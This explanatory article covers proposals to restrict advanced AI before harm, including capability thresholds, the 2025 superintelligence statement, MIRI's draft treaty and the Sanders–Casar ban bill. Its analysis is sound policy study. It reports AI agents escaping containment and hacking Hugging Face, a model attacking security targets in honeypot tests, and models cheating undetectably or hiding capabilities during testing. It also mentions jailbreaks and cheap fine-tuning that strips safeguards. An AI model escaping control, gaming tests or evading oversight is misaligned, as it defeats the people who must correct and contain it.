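# Restricting Advanced AI Capability Before Harm Is Shown

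## What it means to restrict a capability

Restrictions on advanced AI capability are laws or proposed laws that limit what an AI system may be able to do, or that place duties on a company because of what its system can do. Most product law responds to injuries, but these rules take effect before the injury they are meant to prevent. Governments have treated a few other technologies similarly, including nuclear weapons, strong encryption and some research on pathogens. The AI debate centres on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Supporters of early restriction argue that the worst outcome, a permanent loss of human control, could not be undone. Opponents reply that lawmakers would be forbidding something useful based on a prediction.

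GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a general-purpose model that can also find flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), during expert-led testing it found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and combined them into a working attack. When the browser opened a prepared file, the attacker could run commands on the underlying machine. The model also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. Software companies can use this skill to fix their own products, but criminals can also use it to break into other people's systems.

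### Four legal responses to one model

If someone uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network, the most familiar response is to punish the break-in. Raus (2026) argues for this approach in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If an AI system hacks a network or commits fraud, the state should enforce existing laws and amend them narrowly where they fall short. This approach requires no theory of what makes AI dangerous, but it does require a culprit, who is easy to identify when a person directed the model and harder to identify when the model broke in without anyone's instruction.

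A legislature could instead regulate the sale of the model for that purpose. OpenAI could then sell Astra freely for bookkeeping or translation but would need a licence to offer it for writing attack code. OpenAI already imposes a similar restriction itself by reserving Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers, and it plans to extend them to defenders through a programme named Daybreak Blue. Regulating such sales and punishing break-ins are both use-based rules, which apply because of what people use an AI system for or the harm it does.

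Controls on sale work only as well as the seller can distinguish permitted uses from forbidden ones. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its restrictions, and found that it refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves roughly one request in twelve for other layers of protection to catch. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards may stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

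The law could instead put duties on the developer, such as outside audits, whatever its customers do. Such a developer-based (or entity-based) rule applies because of the company's size or activity. One example is the Frontier Act, which members of the US House of Representatives introduced as a bill in July 2026. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill's audits and assessments depend on a company's revenue and resources. Such a law would cover Astra because a large company built it, but it might miss an equally capable model from a small company.

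A model-based rule avoids that gap by depending on a property of the model. The property may be a capability that testers have measured, or it may be training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Training compute is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the danger the rule is meant to address. It is useful because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas testers can measure capabilities only once the model exists. However, training compute does not show whether the model can break into a browser, for example, and company revenue is an even cruder proxy.

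Finally, the law could forbid anyone to build the model. Bills introduced in the United States and Britain in September 2026 would do this for superintelligence. They also cover precursors, which are traits, inputs or activities restricted because they could lead to superintelligence. A model like Astra, which nobody has shown to be superintelligent, could therefore be covered if it has a trait listed as a precursor.

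### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a system can do when someone makes it try, whether or not it ever does it. OpenAI's internal safety rules, its Preparedness Framework, define the "Critical" level of cyber capability in these terms. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems, with no human intervention.
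- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Neither condition refers to anything the model has done outside a test. Such capabilities are hard to measure, even for the company that owns the model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how well a model turns known vulnerabilities into exploits, but OpenAI worried that the test material might have been in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. It therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had been made public more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two new vulnerabilities.

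Safeguards added after training make a capability harder to reach but do not remove it, and people can undo them. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* cites research on earlier models in which a small amount of further training removed the safety restrictions for as little as 200 US dollars. Extra tools and supporting software can also give a model abilities that its developer did not see in testing. A regulator assessing the worst case therefore has reason to ask what the model can do without its safeguards.

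General capability is competence across many kinds of task rather than skill at one. A law could in principle restrict writing exploits and leave everything else alone, but in practice the two may be hard to separate. OpenAI first warned about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which reported advances in both coding and cybersecurity. This is unsurprising, since finding a flaw takes mostly the same work whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it. A strict limit on writing exploits could therefore limit programming ability in general.

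Propensity is what a system tends to do unprompted or against instructions, and it can move in the opposite direction from capability. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI built honeypot tests that gave models the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation, some of them perhaps impossible. It placed tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure, so that a model could attack those instead of solving the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked the targets in 56% of tests. Astra, its more capable successor, never did. On these figures, a law triggered by capability would restrict Astra more than GPT-5.6 Sol, while one triggered by propensity would do the reverse.

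However, the figures come from the developer and describe one staged environment, so a score of zero does not establish that Astra behaves well elsewhere. Such scores may also become less informative over time. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) summarises research by the UK's AI Security Institute on "cheating", in which a model pursues something outside its task or against its stated rules. The research suggests that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect. If so, measurements of propensity become less reliable as the stakes rise, which is one of the better arguments for regulators to pay attention to capability itself.

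### Two meanings of "before harm is shown"

An advance restriction is a rule that applies to a capability before it has caused the harm people fear. "Before harm is shown" can mean before any harm has occurred, or before the feared catastrophe has occurred. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems had caused some harm, but none had caused a catastrophe such as overthrowing a government or killing a large part of humanity. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts that in July more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, a rival developer, then found that its own models had compromised three organisations.

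Much of the disagreement about these events comes from people counting different harms. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Miotti treats the attack on Hugging Face as a warning of a later disaster, while Raus treats it as a computer crime to be met with existing law and better defensive tools. The attack is evidence for rules on hacking and on the containment of models under test. It supports a ban on superintelligence only with the further premise that similar behaviour in much stronger systems would lead to catastrophe.

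Supporters of a ban cannot be asked to demonstrate that premise by pointing to the catastrophe, because a rule that required human extinction as evidence could never be applied. They still need evidence of another kind, such as capability tests, measured propensities, lesser incidents and arguments about how intelligence relates to power, and each of these is open to challenge.

The question became practical in 2026, when developers began to report the capabilities in their own products. In February OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as "High" in cyber capability. On August 7 it said it could not rule out that Astra was "Critical", and on September 1 it concluded that Astra was. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release two days later, on the same day that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence. OpenAI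 wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged its own safeguards sufficient, so the designation is not an independent finding. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports an outside finding from November, when the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI within research and development. Its estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up its own development, but falls well short of showing a self-sustaining loop of recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same.

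### Duties, pauses and bans

The mildest form of advance restriction is a duty triggered by capability. The developer may build and sell the model but must, for example, test it, report on it or guard it. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill of July 2026, would require companies developing advanced AI systems to maintain ways of suspending or shutting them down. OpenAI's framework sets similar duties within one company, requiring stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level during development as well as before release.

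A conditional pause goes further and stops the work until a condition is met. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Bernie Sanders and Casar, would halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models. Sanders's Senate office quotes earlier pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and complains that none took meaningful steps to honour them. That complaint is somewhat too strong, because OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and held back a larger run until August 28. But OpenAI decided for itself when to end the pause, which is presumably what the bill's sponsors want to change.

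A pause is stricter when its condition is harder to meet. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organised a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the prohibition was to last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable. This proposal is a conditional pause in form, but it would have the effect of a ban if scientists never agreed.

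A permanent ban has no condition for lifting it. Sanders and Casar propose a temporary pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Miotti wants the ban without a general slowdown, arguing in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a slower path to superintelligence leads to the same danger and that other AI development should continue.

Several common arguments against a ban are weaker against a duty. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* objects that "You can’t ban something that doesn’t exist." But Astra exists, and a law could attach duties to what testers find in it. Raus objects that no technical, scientific or legal definition establishes when a system has become superintelligent. A threshold like OpenAI's also contains vague words ("many", "hardened"), but a regulator who misreads it imposes an unnecessary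 audit, whereas a violation under the Sanders and Casar proposal could bring up to 20 years in prison. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, objects that a ban would sacrifice benefits. In its *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), ITIF president Daniel Castro lists medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families among the possible benefits of more capable AI. A duty would delay some of these benefits and make them more expensive, but it would not rule them out.

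Other objections apply to duties too, though less strongly than to a ban. Raus doubts that China would observe a ban, and heavy enough duties would also slow American companies relative to Chinese ones. His broader claim, that policy should address conduct rather than capability, counts against even the lightest duty if it is right.

Milder measures may also fail to prevent what supporters of restriction fear. For example, a duty to report on the first superintelligent system will not satisfy someone who believes that system would escape control. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out that pre-release testing happens only once a dangerous model already exists inside the company, where thieves could copy it or staff could release it by accident. A sufficiently advanced model might also recognise the test and hide what it can do. OpenAI accepts part of this reasoning,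 since it applies its safeguards against unauthorised actions to internal development as well as to public release. The think tank concludes that policymakers should decide in advance which systems are too risky to develop at all.

The most severe measures have also been accused of making intelligence a crime. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the American bill appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Criminal law already includes endangerment offences, such as drunk driving, in which creating a risk is a crime even if no one is hurt. The objection therefore depends on whether building a very capable system creates that kind of risk.

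## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the public call of October 2025, is one sentence long. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and they set two conditions that must hold before anyone lifts it:

- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
- "strong public buy-in"

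Lifting the prohibition would require both scientific consensus and strong public support. Scientists would have to agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, which is harder than agreeing that someone could. The sentence does not specify who would enact the prohibition, who would decide that a consensus exists, or how much public support counts as strong.

The institute's own definitions differ too. A preamble to the statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most" instead. A system that beat every human at most office work but could not run a long scientific project might meet the press release's definition but not the preamble's.

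The signatories have little else in common politically. They include Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, as did evangelical leaders and an AI adviser to the Pope. The number of signatures is uncertain. The statement's site showed 71,390 in late July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition, but the institute's list of open letters showed 134,015 about a week later.

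People could sign for different reasons, since the preamble lists economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security alongside human extinction, so the signatures are better evidence of opposition to a race than of agreement about extinction. The institute also released a US poll in which 64% of respondents thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The poll does not establish this, because someone who rejects unregulated development may still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

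Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the call, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the condition of scientific consensus but not the condition of public support, because the public could refuse a system that every scientist considered safe.

### How the demand changed after 2023

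The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) had a narrower aim. Its signatories, 31,810 by the institute's count, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium only if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm caused by AI.

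The 2023 letter would have temporarily stopped work on the next generation of models, whatever they could do. The 2025 statement has no time limit, but it would allow the next generation unless it was superintelligent. *AISN 65*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, contrasts the 2023 letter's specific policy and clear time frame with the 2025 statement's broad coalition. The coalition is probably broader because the statement doesn't specify a policy, but a government that wanted to carry out the prohibition would have to decide which training run to stop.

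### A treaty that would carry it out

One detailed answer comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors obviously cannot wait to observe that, so the draft uses training compute as a proxy:

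| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer declares code and data; US and Chinese inspectors must approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

These limits cover models far short of superintelligence. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the ceiling. By the middle of that year, 50 to 100 models had exceeded it. People could keep using those models but not substantially retrain them. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because they do not know where the danger begins and think a limit that is too high would be much worse than one that is too low.

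To enforce the limits, governments would have to locate AI chips. Within 120 days, each country would move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, into declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed, they would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore reach the monitored range but would struggle to reach the prohibited one. At the declared facilities, inspectors could measure power use, install cameras, limit the data rate between chips and rerun declared work to check the results. New chips would be easier to track, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors.

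Limits on compute alone would become less effective over time because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and the small cluster could train it within a week. The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable or more efficient to train, with exceptions for applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. Officials would interview researchers, monitor where they work and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

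Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and the treaty's research restrictions would also be its hardest part to verify. A large secret project needs many people and chips, but a handful of researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed. Inspecting a suspected site would also require consensus on an executive council whose initial members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly compensates for this weakness by letting each country rely on its own intelligence services.

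The restrictions would last until conditions were safer, potentially for decades. One possible requirement for lifting them is a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The draft borrows heavily from arms control. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will to adopt it does not exist, and they suggest starting with transparency measures.

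### The argument for acting first

Supporters of early restriction do not all argue in the same way, but their main case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The loss would be irreversible. Scher and colleagues defend this by distinguishing a permanent loss of human control from disasters such as war, which humanity would probably survive.
2. Warning may be short. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a later MIRI paper, argues that there may be no visible sign before governments lose the ability to restrain AI.
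3. Remedies after the event would be useless. Barnett defends this too, on the ground that nobody can reliably recall a dangerous model once it exists.
4. The burden of proof therefore falls on the builder. The 2023 letter's signatories wanted powerful systems developed only when people had good reason to be confident in their effects, with more confidence required for larger effects.

Irreversibility is the easiest of these to accept, because it concerns how bad the outcome would be, not how likely it is. If an AI system permanently removed people from power, nobody could correct the mistake.

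The claim about warning is easier to dispute. According to Barnett, nobody knows how far AI chips can spread before governments lose track of them, or how to measure whether a system could start a runaway process of AI research. Scher and colleagues think that AI systems able to automate research could produce much stronger successors within months or a few years. Events in 2026 partly support this. OpenAI's models went from "High" to "Critical" cyber capability in about seven months, less time than most legislatures need to pass a law. But the company identified the capability before release, so developers do get some warning of some dangers.

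Courts could award damages after an ordinary accident, but not after one that destroyed the courts themselves. Barnett's more practical point is that trained models are easy to copy. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training already leaves copies on many machines. A country could delete its dangerous model and still be unable to prove to a rival that it had done so. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before training, because afterwards they would have to monitor even small computers.

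However, Barnett's category of "catastrophically dangerous" systems is broad enough to include models that could substantially help to build a dangerous successor, and models that someone could modify to do so. A government using that definition would stop more threats but also forbid many systems that would never have hurt anyone.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises alone. Someone could say that a new particle accelerator might destroy the planet without warning and beyond remedy, and physicists could still reasonably ask why they should believe it. Scher and colleagues answer with expert opinion, citing a survey in which 38% of respondents, drawn from leading AI conferences, saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Whether greater intelligence is dangerous in itself is a separate dispute.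 Even if it is, supporters have to show that a restriction would reduce the danger enough to justify its drawbacks.

### The arithmetic of a ban

A simple rule makes that comparison explicit. Let Δp be the cut in the probability of catastrophe that a restriction achieves, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost of restricting. A government should restrict if

Δp × L > C.

If the cost is 1 and the loss is 1,000, the restriction breaks even when Δp, the reduction in risk, is 1/1,000, or 0.1 percentage points. A ban that lowered the risk from 5% to 4.9% would break even, and one that lowered it to 4% would have a benefit of 10 for a cost of 1.

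The rule depends on how much a ban reduces the risk, not on how large the risk is. Scher and colleagues write that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and most people would agree. But a ban that left the chance at 10% would have no benefit, however terrible extinction is.

The result can also change sign, as these invented figures show:

| Case | Risk without ban | Risk with ban | Benefit | Cost | Net |
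|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ban works modestly | 5% | 4% | 10 | 1 | +9 |
| It also delays valuable medicines | 5% | 4% | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| A less careful developer takes the lead | 5% | 6% | −10 | 1 | −11 |

Delayed medicines raise the cost of a ban. At a cost of 20, a ban has to reduce the risk by 2 percentage points to break even. ITIF's Daniel Castro, who counts medical breakthroughs among the benefits a ban would sacrifice, could accept this break-even rule and still reject the ban. Supporters reply that medicine does not need superintelligence, and the MIRI treaty exempts drug discovery for this reason. How much such an exemption lowers the cost depends on whether specialised tools can find most of the cures that a more general system would, which nobody yet knows.

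Winter and Bullock (2026), researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, point out in *Radical Optionality* that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, a benefit that counts against a ban. If a ban lowered AI risk by one percentage point but gave up a one-point reduction in the risk of an equally large disaster, its net benefit would be zero even before subtracting its cost.

Some advocates of precaution treat extinction as an infinite loss, so that even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock doubt that AI's risks are any more infinite than its benefits. Treating the loss as infinite would also make the precautionary rule useless, because any ban that reduced the risk at all would be justified no matter what people gave up for it, and any ban that raised the risk slightly would be infinitely bad. Treating the loss as large but finite at least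 lets people compare policies.

### Whether rivals would continue

The third case in the table depends on what happens abroad. Raus doubts that China would observe a ban, and Winter and Bullock think that research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. This objection applies most strongly to national bans, such as those in the American and British bills of September 2026. Scher and colleagues concede much of the objection. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause without worldwide enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next country caught up.

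The 6% in the table assumes a 30% chance that a rival continues and a 20% chance that its system causes a catastrophe, with no risk if everyone stops. On those figures, a ban lowers the risk only if the chance of a rival continuing is below about 25%. That threshold depends heavily on the assumption that the rival is four times as dangerous as the developer it replaces. If the rival's system carried a 6% risk instead of 20%, the ban would be worth having even with an 80% chance that the rival continued. People who trust their own country's developers therefore have more reason to fear losing the lead than people who think no company can control superintelligence.

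Scher and colleagues respond to the objection by proposing a treaty instead of a national ban. They argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, including the government that built it, so each major power has a selfish reason to stop if it can see that the others have stopped. Members would keep access to AI chips and could sell them to one another, while non-members would face export controls and then sanctions. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

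This works only for governments that share the fear. A government that expects to control superintelligence would see the treaty as giving up a decisive advantage, and might sign it while continuing in secret. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders could have to choose between tolerating the risk of a covert project and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. Barnett adds that enforcement might in extreme cases require military force. A strike on another nuclear power's data centres could cause a catastrophe, which has to be counted among the treaty's risks.

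### The literature on precaution

An old problem for the precautionary principle is that a safeguard may itself cause a disaster. In its strictest form, as Winter and Bullock describe it, the principle forbids anything that might endanger the public unless its proponent can prove it safe. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a principle forbids the precautions as well. For example, a regulator who keeps a new drug off the market protects some patients from side effects but leaves others untreated. A ban on superintelligence could similarly prolong diseases, provoke a conflict or give governments new powers of surveillance, so the strict principle would forbid the ban too.

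Sunstein's objection refutes the strict principle but not the rule above, which counts harm on both sides. Sunstein accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. On surveillance, Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because if a company succeeds, perhaps one to ten people could control superintelligence. That comparison assumes somebody could control superintelligence, but their main argument is that nobody yet knows how.

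Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher, tried to say when it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) he built on conditions from John Rawls's political philosophy:

- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
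- The outcomes under discussion are realistic possibilities.

Superintelligence seems to meet the condition about missing probabilities. Much of the AI debate is about whether catastrophe is realistic. The condition about gains is harder to meet, since a person with an incurable illness may care a great deal about a faster route to treatment. Supporters of a ban can answer that it would leave existing AI in use, so the cautious option guarantees more than it first appears to. Gardiner's approach also requires an option that is actually cautious. If a ban could end with a reckless rival building superintelligence, its worst outcome is as bad as that of continuing development, and worst-case reasoning no longer favours it.

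David Collingridge described a related timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can change its course easily but does not know what needs changing. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so entrenched that change is slow and expensive. Barnett's argument is an extreme version of the worry about acting late, in which control becomes impossible.

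Winter and Bullock worry more about acting early. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run reportedly cost less than $6 million. Rules like this are also difficult to remove once an industry and a regulator have adapted to them. Collingridge recommended choices that people can later correct, which gives some support to restriction, because a parliament can repeal a mistaken ban but could not recall a superintelligence that had escaped control. However, a ban could also delay medical treatments, and repealing it would not help people who had died waiting for them.

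A different objection is that the figures in any such calculation are worthless. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that forecasters have no comparable past events to count and no tested theory from which to derive a probability, so their estimates are personal judgements expressed as numbers. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that experts' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. With the figures used here, the decision depends on a tenth of a percentage point, and no forecaster can defend an estimate that precise.

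Supporters can reasonably reply that a government that declines to act is also relying on a guess, because treating the risk as negligible assumes a probability, even if it is unstated. Gardiner's test was designed for cases without reliable probabilities, so the objection does not rule it out, although the test's other conditions must still be met.

Winter and Bullock agree that no scientific method can settle whether the benefits of AI outweigh its risks. They rely instead on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. But people can draw that lesson only from technologies that humanity survived, so it is weak evidence about one that might end human history. Measures that are burdensome or hard to undo need more than a guess to justify them, so the unreliability of the numbers counts much more against them than against measures that impose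 little burden.

### Building the power to act while waiting

Winter and Bullock propose what they call radical optionality, in which governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on being able to regulate well later. Developers would report test results and security measures to a government agency, and independent auditors would check their claims. Employees could report serious dangers without being punished, even if their employer had broken no law. Governments would hire specialists and test models themselves. Agencies, which can act faster than legislatures, would keep legal definitions up to date.

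The word "radical" refers to the spending. Winter and Bullock argue that if AI might bring a change as large as the industrial revolution, a measure with only a 5% chance of helping is worth paying for, even if the money is probably wasted. The burden on companies could be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also think that starting early is essential, because recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years.

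Barnett wants to preserve the same freedom to act later and recommends several of the same measures, including mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection. But he thinks information alone will not preserve that freedom, and that governments would also have to know where the chips are, discourage sales to many small buyers and keep chip manufacturing concentrated. None of this would halt AI development, and he describes the present burden as relatively small.

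They disagree most about when waiting has to stop. Winter and Bullock favour rules that take effect only when a specified trigger occurs, such as a model passing a threshold for dangerous capability, which avoids the need to predict a date. But a capability test comes after training, when, according to Barnett, a dangerous model may already be impossible to recall. A trigger based on training compute would come early enough, but it would also stop some harmless models. Waiting for test results is safer if dangerous abilities develop gradually, so that weaker models show signs of them first.

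## The American and British bills to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause work on any AI system that takes 10²⁵ or more operations to train and permanently forbid systems with certain capabilities, whatever their training compute. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced the bill on September 3, 2026, and released the full text on September 23. It is S. 5493 in the Senate, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it remains in committee.

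The bill is unlikely to pass soon. When it appeared, Republicans controlled Congress, and lawmakers had struggled to agree on much milder rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The day before, President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that "We will only encourage superintelligence," as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. The bill has some support inside the industry. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, endorsed a ban and called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, shares the worry and praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

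### What the American bill would do

The pause would start immediately. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length would therefore depend partly on politics. A president who disliked the pause could shorten it by hiring quickly and approving lenient rules, and a Congress that refused to fund the department could prolong it for years.

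The compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations is ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. DeepSeek-V3 exceeds MIRI's ceiling but falls well below this threshold. A cluster of 16 H100 chips would need about 20 years to reach 10²⁵ operations, so the pause would affect only developers with large data centres, probably including all the leading ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

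Once the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release. Officials could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. The department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement.

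According to Reason, the permanent ban would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a forbidden system. An investor could break the law by paying for a training run, and a hobbyist could break it by keeping a downloaded model. Deployment includes use inside the company, so a developer could not avoid the ban by keeping its model off the market. That is consistent with the sponsors' worry about loss of control, since a model could escape from a laboratory before anyone sold it.

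The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. American courts generally treat people as reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An engineer might think that a new model probably lacks any forbidden trait but know there is a serious chance that it has one. If she trains it anyway, a jury might find her reckless. A colleague who never suspected the danger would have a defence. That defence gives companies some reason to avoid tests that might reveal a trait, although a developer who skips a test for fear of the result has arguably already disregarded the risk.

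Certain decision-makers at AI companies, and unaffiliated individuals, could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could forfeit their intellectual property and other assets, and could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains this as forced dissolution and a permanent end to business. Prosecutors might hesitate to seek it against Google, for example, because hundreds of millions of people rely on its email and maps.

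### The competing definitions of superintelligence

The sponsors' description of superintelligence changed as the bill developed. Sanders and Casar published a summary on September 3, before the text was ready. A statement from Sanders's office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, is looser than the summary. The September 23 press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, differs from both. Stan reports what the bill contains. In each version, a system needs to meet only one of the tests to qualify.

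| Document | Comparison with humans | Test of power |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, September 3 | Matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or someone could easily modify it to do so | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
| Statement from Sanders's office | Surpasses human intelligence | Can overthrow human governments, or has dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands |
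| Press release, September 23 | Exceeds human performance across most domains | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |
| Bill text, as Stan reports it | Exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" could decide a case, because a system that did every kind of office work exactly as well as the people it replaced would be superintelligent under the summary but not under the later wording. The summary also covers systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the threshold. That would help a regulator deal with a model whose abilities appear only after a little further training, but it would also hold a developer responsible for modifications that other people might make.

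All the versions leave it unclear which humans a system should be compared with. "Human cognitive performance" could refer to an average adult, a trained professional or the best person alive. Most adults cannot write a working computer program, so a system might exceed average performance at programming years before it could compete with a good engineer. The choice of comparison could easily move the date of a violation by several years.

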